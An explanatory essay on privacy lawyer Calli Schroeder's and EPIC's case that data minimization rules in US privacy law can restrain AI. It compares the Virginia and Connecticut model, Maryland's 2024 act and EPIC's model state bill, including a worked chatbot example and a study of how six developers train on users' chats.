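# Calli Schroeder on data minimization and privacy law as a way to regulate AI

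## Schroeder's position and the state privacy laws before 2024

Calli Schroeder is an American privacy lawyer who directs the AI and Human Rights Program at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, D.C. She argues that laws limiting what personal data companies may collect and use would also restrain harmful uses of artificial intelligence. She has made this argument piecemeal in interviews, testimony and posts for EPIC, and much of its legal detail comes from EPIC and her colleagues there.

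Schroeder joined EPIC in 2021 and leads its international work, which involves commenting on foreign governments' policies and dealing with data protection authorities abroad. Before joining, according to EPIC's profile *Calli Schroeder*, she held a research fellowship at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), interned with Julie Brill, then a Federal Trade Commissioner, and did international privacy compliance and security work for clients of law firms and compliance companies. She has a law degree from the University of Colorado. EPIC was founded in 1994 and does advocacy, research and litigation. Schroeder contributed to its June 2024 scorecard for AI legislation, which Williams (2024) wrote.

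Schroeder complained in The Guardian's *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business* (2023) that policymakers still set privacy against innovation "when it doesn't have to be confrontational that way". *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), a post that EPIC lists under her name, criticizes the administration's plan for AI legislation because it omits general privacy protections and does not address AI's use of personal data.

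### Data minimization in two versions

Personal data is information that points to a particular person, such as a name and address, a phone's advertising identifier, or a log of where the phone has been. Data minimization is the rule that an organisation may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose. *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025) traces the rule to the Fair Information Practice Principles, a code for handling personal records that grew out of a US government committee's work in 1973, and to the Privacy Act of 1974, which applied to federal agencies but not to companies.

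The rule's strictness depends on who picks the purpose. Francis, a policy counsel at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, distinguishes procedural from substantive minimization. Procedural minimization, the version in most state laws, limits a company to the data it needs for whatever purposes it has disclosed. Substantive minimization limits it to the data it needs for the product or service the consumer asked for.

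Suppose a flashlight app records its users' location. Under a procedural rule, a regulator asks whether location data is necessary for the purposes listed in the developer's privacy policy. If the policy lists advertising, location is plausibly necessary for that purpose, and the developer may collect it. Under a substantive rule, the regulator asks whether the data is necessary to provide what the user wanted, which is a working flashlight. The flashlight works equally well without location data, so the developer may not collect it, whatever the policy says.

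The example slightly oversimplifies the law. Virginia and Connecticut both class precise location as sensitive data and require companies to get the user's consent before processing it, so the developer would at least have to show a consent box. EPIC has a low opinion of such boxes, and its proposals would let companies rely on consent only in limited circumstances.

The wording of the weaker rule comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which helps explain why its defenders can call it minimization. The regulation requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, and the Virginia and Connecticut statutes use nearly the same phrase. EPIC's *Data Minimization* explains that under the European rule a company must first establish one of six legal grounds for handling the data, and that clicking "I accept"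 on a long and confusing policy does not count as consent. Most of the US states that have passed general privacy laws have copied the necessity test without requiring a legal ground first.

### Where a limit on data would touch an AI system

Data minimization rules first affect AI when developers gather training data. Solove and Hartzog's *The Great Scrape* describes personal data as "grist" for facial recognition, deepfakes and large language models, and developers obtain much of it by scraping, the automated copying of websites. A substantive minimization rule is hard for a scraper to comply with, because the people in the data never requested a product from it. But many US privacy laws don't cover publicly available information, so a state could adopt a very strict minimization rule that still doesn't apply to most of the open web.

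Companies also train models on data that customers gave them for another purpose, which lawyers call secondary use. In an example from California's privacy regulations, a customer who stores files in the cloud would not reasonably expect the provider to use them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation" and asked for binding limits on secondary use for training (Kak, 2023). Kak is not part of EPIC, but her argument closely resembles Schroeder's.

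A third kind of use needs no new data collection. Data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal records, label people "financially challenged" or "depression sufferer" based on their purchases and browsing. In TIME's *How AI Is Changing What Companies Know About Their Customers* (November 2026), Schroeder said that sorting so much data once took "lots of manpower and a lot of time", and that AI removes this obstacle. If she is right, the records a company already holds become more revealing as its tools improve, which is a reason to limit how long it may keep them. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025) found in *The State of Privacy* that most states' definitions of personal data leave out inferences, so a guess that someone is depressed may get less protection than the purchase records behind it.

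The same report describes a 2024 New York Times investigation, which found that carmakers including General Motors were selling driving records to data brokers such as LexisNexis. Insurers bought the records and used them to raise drivers' premiums, often without the drivers' knowledge. A substantive rule would block the carmaker's sale because the driver asked only for a car, so the records would never reach the insurer's pricing system.

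Data minimization would do much less about a lender whose model treats applicants unfairly based on repayment records the lender properly holds. It governs a model's inputs, and some harms arise even when those inputs are legitimate. EPIC's own programme reflects this limit, since it also includes a ban on discriminatory uses of data, published risk assessments and a right to opt out of profiling (the automated evaluation of a person).

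### The Virginia and Connecticut model

The United States has no federal privacy law that covers personal data across most of the economy. Congress came closest in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill, which contained a substantive minimization rule, never became law, but Washington state's My Health My Data Act included a similar test the next year. IAPP's *Unpacking the shift towards substantive data minimization rules in proposed legislation* explains that the Washington act lets a company collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose or as far as necessary to provide a requested product.

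Most general state privacy laws went the other way. California passed the first in 2018. Industry lobbyists then worked on a Washington state bill that failed, but its text became the basis of Virginia's 2021 law. According to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an Amazon lobbyist gave the Virginia bill to its sponsor, and it passed about six weeks after it was introduced. Connecticut passed a somewhat stronger version in 2022. By December 2024, nineteen states had comprehensive laws, but EPIC regards only California's law and Maryland's 2024 law as containing real minimization. In IAPP's *Maryland adds new dimension to US comprehensive state privacy law patchwork*, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, described most of the state laws as "copycats of each other."

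Under a law of this type, a company writes a privacy policy and may then collect what is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for its purposes "as disclosed to the consumer". EPIC mainly criticizes that last phrase. The company chooses the purposes, so it also chooses the limit, and it has a strong incentive to describe those purposes broadly. Privacy lawyers use the term "notice and choice" for the general approach, in which a company may use data as it likes if it discloses the use and, in some cases, lets people opt out.

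*Data Minimization in the United States' Emerging Privacy Landscape* (2024), from CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, notes that the majority rule requires consent for uses incompatible with the disclosed purposes. EPIC's summary, that companies may do anything they disclose, omits this requirement. A company that collected messages to deliver them would need consent to train a model on them years later. The requirement constrains well-advised companies less than careless ones, because a well-advised company can write "to develop and improve our services" into its policy at the start and argue that training falls under it.

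Residents may ask a company for a copy of their data, for corrections and for deletion, and in most of these states they may opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some profiling. They must make these requests to each company separately, and hundreds or thousands of firms may hold their records. Connecticut made opting out easier by requiring companies to honour a browser signal that does it automatically, although the legislature gave no regulator the power to specify how the signal should work. Of the nine states at the bottom of the EPIC ranking, only Texas requires companies to honour such signals. The definition of a sale is also narrow, so a platform that lets advertisers target people using their data, without handing the data over, may not count as selling it.

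Many of the statutes exempt any institution covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, or by HIPAA, the federal law on medical records, even for data that the federal law does not protect. This matters a good deal for AI because banks are among the most likely users of automated scoring. EPIC and government officials have objected to these exemptions. Connecticut's attorney general asked the legislature in early 2024 to scale them back, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that November that they leave much financial data unprotected.

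Only the state attorney general can enforce the statute. It contains no private right of action, so a person whose data a company has misused cannot sue under it. Some states also give companies a right to cure, a period in which to fix a violation before the state can act.

EPIC's best evidence that private lawsuits matter comes from Illinois, where a 2008 biometric privacy law lets individuals sue. Litigation under that law led Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to stop selling its face database to private companies. This supports Schroeder's claim that privacy statutes can restrain AI products. It is weaker evidence for data minimization, because the law works mainly by requiring notice and consent before a company collects a faceprint, and much of its effect on Clearview came from the right to sue.

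### The January 2025 scorecard

EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund first graded the state laws in February 2024. Of the fourteen laws that existed then, six failed and none earned an A. In the second edition, published in January 2025, the groups graded all nineteen laws, awarding points out of 100 as follows.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| State enforcement, including power to write rules and absence of a right to cure | 22 |
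| Private right of action | 14 |
| Data minimization | 14 |
| Limits on secondary use and disclosure | 12 |
| Impact assessments and the right to opt out of profiling | 12 |
| Bans on manipulative design and unfair marketing | 7 |
| Strong definitions | 6 |
| Rights of access, correction and deletion | 6 |
| Ban on discriminatory uses of data | 5 |
| Data security | 2 |

The 14 points for minimization consisted of 7 for a rule tying data to the requested product or a listed purpose, 4 for a "strictly necessary" standard for sensitive data, and 3 for a duty to delete. States could earn extra points, including 10 for an independent privacy agency and 5 for prohibiting especially harmful uses of AI. They lost up to 5 points for exempting whole institutions.

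California came first with 69 points and a B+, helped by its agency. Maryland got a B−. Colorado, New Jersey, Minnesota, Oregon and Delaware fell in the C range, and Connecticut, New Hampshire and Montana got Ds. Virginia scored 11 points, and Iowa came last with 4. EPIC's press release, *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), gives eight Fs, and EPIC repeated that figure to a House working group, but the scorecard itself lists nine: Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Virginia, Utah, Tennessee and Iowa. Nine is the better figure because the scorecard names the states.

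Both organisations that graded the laws also lobby for stronger ones, and the same report recommends a model bill that EPIC helped to write. The grading weights reflect this position. Rights of access, correction and deletion, the core of a Virginia-style law, earn 6 points in total. A state with full marks for those rights, for its definitions and for data security would have 14 points and an F. Someone who considered individual rights the most important part of privacy law could grade the same statutes quite differently.

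The grades are also based on the text of the statutes and regulations, so they do not measure whether companies in California collect less data than companies in Iowa. They are best read as measures of how far each law is from the one EPIC would like. The criticisms behind the grades are more reliable because anyone can check that the statutes contain the disclosure clause and lack a right to sue.

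### Lobbying and the case for consistency

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund blame lobbying for the nearly identical privacy laws that so many states passed. They cite a count by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, which identified 445 active lobbyists and firms representing Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google, Apple and industry groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. The two groups think this is an undercount because state records are so opaque. The count shows that the industry had many lobbyists in these states, but not how many of them worked on privacy or whether they changed any votes.

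Legislators' own accounts are stronger evidence. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky state senator whose stricter bill lost to a Virginia-style one, told a Vermont committee in 2024 that everyone had urged him to follow Virginia and "no one could explain why". Politico reported that a lobbyist told Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov that industry would find the Connecticut version too difficult to comply with. After hearing the same lobbyist testify in Maryland that industry would be happy with it, Zolnikov strengthened his bill.

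TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, wrote to a Minnesota legislator in January 2024 that twelve states had already borrowed from the Virginia and Connecticut framework, and that each new concept or changed definition could confuse consumers and significantly raise compliance costs. The argument has some merit, because a business that sells in a dozen states can write one policy and build one opt-out page if the laws match. The cost of a mismatch is also harder on a small business than on Amazon.

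But this argument supports uniform laws, which could be strict. It favours the Virginia and Connecticut text only because that text spread first, and the Montana episode suggests that the industry's view of what it could comply with depended on what the alternative was. EPIC nonetheless made some concession when it drafted its State Data Privacy Act with Consumer Reports in 2024. It started from Connecticut's law and strengthened it, partly because legislators already knew the text and partly to offer businesses the consistency they had asked for.

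## The 2024 proposals: Maryland, the model state act and the American Privacy Rights Act

EPIC's alternative to the Virginia and Connecticut text comes from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that failed in 2022. The bill would have let a company collect, use or transfer ordinary personal data only where this was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service the person had requested, or to serve a purpose listed in the bill. For sensitive data, it required that this be "strictly necessary" and allowed fewer of the listed purposes.

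In early 2023 EPIC turned this language into a model bill for the states, as it recounts in *The State Data Privacy Act: A Proposed Model State Privacy Bill* (2024). Several legislatures took it up. Fitzgerald and Schwartz report in *A New Model for State Privacy Legislation* (2025) that Maine came within a few votes of passing a strong privacy law and that Vermont's legislature passed one, which the governor vetoed. In Maryland, Governor Wes Moore signed the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* on 9 May 2024.

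### Maryland's law

The act covers companies that handle the personal data of at least 35,000 Maryland residents, or of 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. A company may collect ordinary data only to the extent "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a particular product or service that the consumer requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for such a product or service, and it may not sell sensitive data at all. An earlier draft also required the consumer's consent for sensitive data. Legislators deleted that requirement, so a company cannot use consent to justify handling sensitive data in a way that fails the necessity test.

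The act's test for sensitive data applies to all processing, which includes collecting, using, storing and analyzing data, but its test for ordinary data applies only to collection. Francis points out that a limit on collection is inherently narrower than a limit on processing. Once a company has lawfully collected ordinary data, a clause close to Connecticut's requires consent for further processing only if the purpose is "neither reasonably necessary to, nor compatible with, the disclosed purposes".

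This complicates EPIC's view that Maryland has real data minimization. *Data minimization is the key to a meaningful privacy law* (Williams and Fitzgerald, 2024) gives the example of a ride-share app that keeps tracking a passenger after the ride, or tells data brokers that it dropped her at a doctor's office. Maryland's law would stop both, because precise location is sensitive data. The law offers less protection for data such as the text of a search query, because once the company has collected it, the company's own disclosures again affect how it may be used.

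Maryland's exceptions let companies comply with other laws, defend legal claims and respond to fraud or security incidents. Companies may also use data internally to recall products, repair errors and run operations that a consumer would reasonably expect. Connecticut's law also has an exception for internal research to develop or improve products, which Maryland's lacks. A company that relies on an exception must show that it qualifies. Like many of the earlier state laws, Maryland's exempts whole financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and it also exempts data used in the business of insurance.

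Two other provisions apply fairly directly to AI. A company whose data processing carries a heightened risk of harm must document an assessment of that processing, "including an assessment for each algorithm that is used". The act's ban on unlawful discrimination covers "publicly available data", which most of its other rules do not cover.

The Consumer Protection Division of the attorney general's office enforces the act. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice, but individuals can't use the section of Maryland's consumer law that normally lets them sue over such practices. For violations up to 1 April 2027, the division may give a company at least 60 days to fix the problem before taking enforcement action.

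The act took effect on 1 October 2025. The *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024), a guide from the technology trade group CCIA, says the act does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026. That reading is open to argument because the clause it relies on mentions only the section on exceptions. In 2025 a Maryland bill, *House Bill 1365*, proposed replacing the collection test with Connecticut's wording, but in June of that year Francis still listed the original test as law.

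### The American Privacy Rights Act and the argument about AI

In April 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the Senate and House commerce committees, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It replaced the two tests in Congress's 2022 bill with one. Under the draft, a company could not collect, process, retain or transfer personal data beyond what was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to provide a requested product or service, or to serve a listed purpose.

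Williams and Fitzgerald argued that the word "proportionate" would still give sensitive data more protection, because what is proportionate depends on the kind of data. They may be right, but regulators and courts would have had to work out a distinction that the 2022 bill spelled out. Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could have enforced the law, and individuals could have sued over many violations. The draft would also have displaced most state privacy laws.

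While the bill was pending, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. The roadmap followed nine forums with more than 150 experts, according to Miller and Hendrix (2024) in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. It called for $32 billion a year in AI research funding outside defense. EPIC, whose AI work Schroeder now directs, responded the same day, 15 May, with *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024). EPIC complained of "few meaningful proposals to address AI safety and harmful impacts" and said the senators had treated AI adoption as good and inevitable.

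That criticism is somewhat harsh. As the law firm Mintz noted in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), the roadmap also asked Congress to pass comprehensive privacy legislation, which EPIC itself recommends. But that request could achieve little without a bill that could pass. A House subcommittee advanced the privacy act in May (Lau and Tolentino, *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2024). In June a revised House draft dropped the ban on discriminatory uses of data, the duty to assess algorithms, and the right to opt out of automated "consequential decisions" on matters such as housing and jobs. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders had their own objections. The committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

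Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified to the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks after the cancelled vote. She argued in *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* that AI systems are "not wholly novel", and that regulators can break them down into data, computing power and labor and apply existing tools to each. She said that starting from scratch mainly serves large companies, because it causes delay and gives them influence over the new rules. EPIC had already endorsed much of this in August 2023, when it published an AI governance framework with AI Now and the advocacy group Accountable Tech. The framework treated data minimization as essential.

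Kak's best example was an FTC case against Amazon. The company had stored children's voiceprints, and the commission rejected its explanation that it would use them to improve Alexa, its voice assistant. A US regulator had therefore already enforced a limit on data retention against a company that wanted the data for AI. But the case relied on the federal children's privacy law, which has no equivalent for adults. Kak told the senators that the only constraint on training with consumer data came from a product's terms of service, which the company can change at will. This slightly understates the state laws, since the Connecticut model requires consent for incompatible uses. Her testimony is better evidence that privacy rules can govern AI than that they already did in 2024.

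She also stressed that data minimization applies whether or not a person consents. Her example was Thrive AI Health, a planned "AI health coach" that would draw on people's sleep, diet, exercise and medical records. Its backers answered privacy concerns by saying that users could choose what to share. The example is weaker than it looks, because someone who signs up for a health coach has requested a service that plausibly needs most of that data, so a substantive rule would probably allow the collection. The rule would do more to stop the company from reusing the records for other purposes.

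Kak's argument about competition has a similar difficulty. She said that limits on reuse would stop large companies from pooling data across services, for example by training models on data from Gmail and Google Drive, and she is probably right. But a company with many popular services could still collect whatever each service needed, while a smaller rival that buys data from others might lose its supply. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

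Industry critics agreed that such a law would restrain AI. Francis cites an October 2024 article in which Paul Lekas and Anton van Seventer called the federal bill a "hidden AI ban" because it would let companies use data only for purposes that Congress had thought of in advance.

### The model act and its compromises

With no federal law in prospect, EPIC returned to state legislation in September 2024 with a new bill, *The State Data Privacy Act* (Fitzgerald, Oates and colleagues, 2024). The bill lists four main drafters, two from EPIC and two from Consumer Reports. Schroeder is not one of them, although it also mentions comments from dozens of people.

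Under the act, a company may collect, process or transfer personal data only as far as it reasonably needs the data to supply a specific product or service the consumer requested (including routine work such as billing and storage) or to send a non-advertising message the consumer would reasonably expect from it. Because the test also covers processing, it closes the gap in Maryland's law.

The standard for sensitive data is again strict necessity, with a ban on sale and consent required before any transfer. The category is broader than Maryland's and includes income level, union membership, all data about minors, and records of a person's activity across unrelated websites.

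The drafters describe the bill as a compromise, and they made large concessions on advertising. A company may use lawfully collected ordinary data to advertise its own products, and it may show a customer ads for them on other websites unless she opts out. The bill bars tracking people across unrelated sites because it classes records of that activity as sensitive. It exempts data covered by the federal financial and medical privacy laws, but not whole banks or hospitals.

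The most important compromise for AI developers concerns new products. Companies told the drafters that they needed personal data for product development, which can mean keeping it indefinitely. Section 10(a)(17) allows them to de-identify data they already hold lawfully, including for internal research to "develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". The result must be data that no one could reasonably link to a person or use to infer information about one. The company must also publicly promise not to re-identify the data and must bind any recipients to the same terms.

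This concession is smaller than it first appears. Connecticut's law already excludes de-identified data, and its research exception lets companies work with identifiable data too. The model act is stricter on product development than the law it amends.

The act makes a more substantial concession to small businesses, which must follow its rules but cannot be sued by individuals. A business qualifies only if it averages no more than $40 million in annual revenue, handles the data of no more than 200,000 people a year for purposes other than payment, and does not transfer personal data for revenue. An AI startup with a million users and no income would fail the second condition, so its users could sue. EPIC later told a House working group that thresholds should depend on the amount of data rather than revenue, because a startup without revenue can still collect huge amounts of data.

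A court could award each person suing a larger company at least $5,000 per violation, plus punitive damages. A company that unlawfully trained a model on 300,000 users' chats could owe $1.5 billion, which helps explain why private lawsuits are contentious. The attorney general, district attorneys and municipal lawyers could also sue, and for an initial period the attorney general could give companies 60 days to fix a violation.

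EPIC and Consumer Reports revised the bill in April 2025, and the main change concerned minors. The 2024 text protected them when a company knew a user's age or willfully disregarded it. The revised bill also protects them when a company should have known the user's age, according to EPIC and Consumer Reports' *State Data Privacy Act Section by Section Summary* (2025).

### A chatbot under three texts

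Suppose a company runs a chatbot for the general public. An adult user asks it to plan a week of meals and mentions that she has diabetes. The company answers, keeps the chat, trains its next model on it and stores the remark about diabetes. It also scrapes public social media posts for training. The company is large enough for all three texts to apply, and its privacy policy lists "developing and improving our services" as a purpose.

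The table uses Connecticut's law as it stood in 2024, Maryland's law as codified (where section 14-4607 of the act became 14-4707) and the September 2024 model act. The answers are interpretations of the wording, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Step | Connecticut model | Maryland | Model act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Allowed: § 42-520(a) | Allowed: § 14-4707(b)(1)(i) | Allowed: § 6(a)(1)(A) |
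| Keep the chat | Allowed for disclosed purposes: § 42-520(a) | Probably allowed for disclosed purposes: § 14-4707(a)(8) | Allowed only while the service needs it: § 6(a)(1) and (4) |
| Train the next model on it | Allowed if disclosed: § 42-520(a); perhaps even if not: § 42-524(b) | Unclear: § 14-4707(a)(8) and (b)(1)(i) | Forbidden with identifiable chats: § 6(a)(1); allowed with de-identified ones: § 10(a)(17) |
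| Store the health remark | Allowed only with consent: § 42-520(a) | Unclear: §§ 14-4701(i) and 14-4707(a)(1) | Allowed only if strictly necessary: § 6(a)(2) |
| Scrape public posts | Mostly outside the law: § 42-515 | Mostly outside the law: § 14-4701(w) and (cc) | Mostly outside the act: § 1(27) and (33) |

Training is the hardest case in Maryland. The company can argue that it needed the chat to answer the question, so the collection was lawful, and that training is a disclosed purpose. The state could reply that a company that gathers chats partly to build its next model is collecting them for something the user never requested. The legislature's omission of the research exception supports the state's reading but is not conclusive, because a company needs an exception only if some rule would otherwise prohibit the training. The company's argument seems slightly stronger on the wording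 alone.

The model act is clearer. The company could claim that training helps to "maintain" the chatbot, but the act separately permits advertising and research with de-identified data, and neither permission would be needed if "maintain" were that broad. One odd result is that the company could use the non-sensitive parts of the chat to target ads at this user but not to train a model.

De-identifying the chat may also be difficult. Removing her name would not be enough if the remaining text still allowed inferences about her. Kak's testimony cites research suggesting that language models can infer detailed, sensitive information from prompts that seem anonymous.

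The model act defines health data as anything that "describes or reveals" a condition, so the remark about diabetes is plainly sensitive. The company could use it to plan the meals but could keep it afterwards only if strictly necessary. Maryland's definition covers data that a company "uses to identify" a person's health status. A remark left unread in a chat log may fall outside it, but a chatbot that remembers the diabetes and adjusts later answers is probably using the data in that way. Under the Connecticut model, the company needs her consent, and if she gives it, the data need only be necessary for the purposes the company disclosed.

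None of the three texts does much to limit scraping, because each excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data. Maryland's exclusion covers information that a company "reasonably believes" a consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public, which includes unrestricted social media posts. It does not cover biometric data that a business collects without the person's knowledge, so faceprints made from scraped photographs could still fall under the law.

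The model act has more exceptions. Personal data still includes posts that a user restricted to a specific audience, sensitive facts inferred by combining several public sources, and data created "through the combination of personal data with publicly available information". A company that trained a model on scraped posts together with its users' chats might therefore bring the posts back under the act, but the drafters did not say whether a training set counts as such a combination.

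## The 2025 dispute over data for training AI

In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2 October 2025), Schroeder said that AI developers seem to believe "the more data, the better". She said this belief explains the technology industry's lobbying against rules that could slow development. She thought the belief was mistaken, because a company that trains a model on huge volumes of data without selecting and cleaning it ends up building on conspiracy theories, stolen information and things that are "wildly inaccurate".

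Those remarks supply one step of a longer argument. Schroeder, a colleague and EPIC supplied the other steps at different times:

1. Developers collect as much data as they can. Schroeder said this in May 2023, in Tech Policy Press' *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*. Technology companies think data is money, she said, and AI companies also think that a model will seem more accurate and intelligent if they train it on more.
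2. Uncurated data makes for poor models. This is her point of October 2025.
3. Collecting so much data puts people at risk. In the 2023 interview, Schroeder explained that harmless facts can reveal a sensitive one when a company combines them. Someone who has been near an abortion clinic and has looked up medical leave from work may be considering an abortion.
4. Legal limits need not hold AI back. EPIC told the White House this in October 2025.
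5. The law should therefore limit companies to the data they need for the product a person requested. Ben Winters, then Schroeder's colleague at EPIC, drew this conclusion in the 2023 interview.

In that interview, Schroeder herself recommended that organisations ask whether generative AI is the right tool for the job, trace where its training data came from, and audit what it produces. These steps would help a company that wanted to minimize data, but none is a legal limit. EPIC lists data minimization among her areas of expertise, so she very probably agrees with Winters's conclusion, though the wording is his and EPIC's.

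### EPIC's comments to the White House

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify, by 27 October, federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI (OSTP 2025). EPIC replied that existing laws were "a necessary protection for those affected by it" and asked the office to withdraw the request. EPIC's comments list no author, but its *Posts by Calli Schroeder* includes a summary of them.

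EPIC pointed out that the federal government has long regulated drugs and airlines to protect consumers. It counted collecting training data without consent among the harms of generative AI, and argued that removing rules punishes companies that paid to comply and rewards those that built their systems illegally. That is a fair complaint about sudden changes in the law, but it would apply equally to repealing a bad rule. The White House had asked only about rules that hinder AI unnecessarily, so it had not treated all regulation as an obstacle.

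The comments don't mention data minimization. They support the general claim that regulation and innovation are compatible but leave open how burdensome a limit on training data in particular would be. In the same consultation, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked Congress to override state laws on how developers train AI models. ICLE takes money from companies on both sides of such questions.

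### Data quality and personal data

Schroeder is right that poor data can produce a poor model. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bloomberg Government that a Meta AI tool trained on Facebook and Instagram posts was "like talking to a caffeine-addled teenager". But good data can also be personal. A developer that curates its data might throw out the rants and keep the well-written accounts of illness, divorce and debt, which are far more sensitive. Removing an anonymous conspiracy theory would improve the training data without protecting anyone's privacy.

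Schroeder's argument therefore needs evidence that models do about as well when developers leave personal data out, but she offered none in the article. Some regulators share her view. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has advised that more data does not automatically improve a system and that developers should use curated datasets containing only the personal data they need (cited in CIPL 2025). However, this is advice about good practice and does not measure how much worse a model performs with less personal data.

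Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, cited the Chinese model DeepSeek as a counterexample to the belief that better AI needs more data. He said it was as good as its rivals "but was developed with a lot less data", though he gave no figures. The example is also doubtful because, in early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had built its model partly from the output of OpenAI's model. If so, DeepSeek would have depended indirectly on the huge dataset used to train OpenAI's model.

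Some evidence also supports the developers. King said that developers have already scraped nearly everything they can, and that Google was willing to pay $60 million for access to Reddit posts, which suggests that it expected the data to be useful. The quality argument seems to justify asking developers to show that they need personal data, but it does not establish that they could do without it.

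### What six developers do with chats

The same shortage makes conversations with chatbots more valuable. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use these conversations. The researchers collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links to narrower policies and help pages, and opened accounts with the chatbots to find the policies that new users see. They coded the contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

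All six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, until it switched to training on them by default. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* dates the change to 25 September 2025.

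The researchers also concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but this finding is less certain. Google does so only with teenagers who opt in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI do so because the companies don't address the subject and accept users from the age of 13. The study is inconsistent about Amazon, since its summary table lists the company as not allowing accounts for that age group. Microsoft says it does not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18.

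Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Anthropic keeps them for five years, or for 30 days if the user has opted out of training. Only Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. The study covers only what companies write in their policies and help pages, so others may do this without disclosing it.

These findings fit Schroeder's description of developers who collect data by default. They also suggest that a leading developer can manage without most people's chats. The companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic competed with the other five while it still asked consumers for permission. Anthropic presumably expected to benefit from changing its policy, but that does not show that it needed the data.

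King and colleagues want the law to require developers to ask users before training on their chats. This is less strict than EPIC's model act, which would allow training only on de-identified chats. It would still matter a good deal, because most users never change a default setting and opting out can be difficult. Kraczon and Sherman studied opt-out processes for EPIC in *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI do not clearly link their opt-out forms for data sharing from their homepages or privacy policies, according to EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026).

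### What counts as necessary

Justin Sherman, EPIC's scholar in residence, objects to the way AI companies use the word "necessary". His February 2025 essay, *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, appears on Schroeder's author page at EPIC but carries his byline. It begins with OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission. Sherman calls the complaint hypocritical because OpenAI had scraped other people's data without asking them.

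Sherman's main argument is against people who defend mass scraping as necessary for building a large language model. He argues that they assume the model should be built, so they never weigh it against the harm to privacy. By the same reasoning, he writes, one could call it necessary to photograph every American, because a national facial recognition system would need the pictures.

The comparison is good because showing that a practice is necessary for a goal does not justify the practice until someone has defended the goal. Sherman is less convincing when he adds that language models are not necessary in the way food and water are. In privacy statutes, "necessary" means only necessary for a purpose, and a company can need data for a trivial product.

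His argument also raises some difficulty for EPIC's own rule, because substantive minimization takes a goal for granted too, which is to provide the product the consumer requested. It would therefore probably allow the AI health coach that Kak criticized. Schroeder was scornful of a similarly personal product, Meta's AI app, when it launched in the spring of 2025: "Anytime 'personalized' is used in a description that means surveillance," she said in a comment that EPIC (2025) reproduced. She may be right, but a rule based on the requested product would not by itself prevent surveillance that a customer had requested. Maryland's law makes it a little easier to raise Sherman's question, because it requires collection to be proportionate as well as necessary.

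CIPL, which more than 85 companies help to fund, wants regulators to read the word more generously. It argues that minimization should not force companies to reduce data "at the expense of effectiveness or utility". One of its examples is a hiring tool whose developer may need data on race and gender to prevent bias. CIPL proposes that a developer define its purpose and how it will measure success, consider less intrusive methods, show that it needs the amount of data it has chosen, limit how long it keeps the data, and review these decisions regularly.

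To justify the amount of data it uses under this test, a developer would have to examine how results change with less data and whether the benefit of adding more levels off. The argument about curation lacks this evidence. CIPL also accepts that data is not necessary if the developer could get the same result with less.

But CIPL then says that developers often cannot predict which data will matter and may need to keep old data for later models. A company could use this reasoning to keep almost everything. The reasoning is hard to reconcile with CIPL's own definition of necessary data as "essential, not merely useful".

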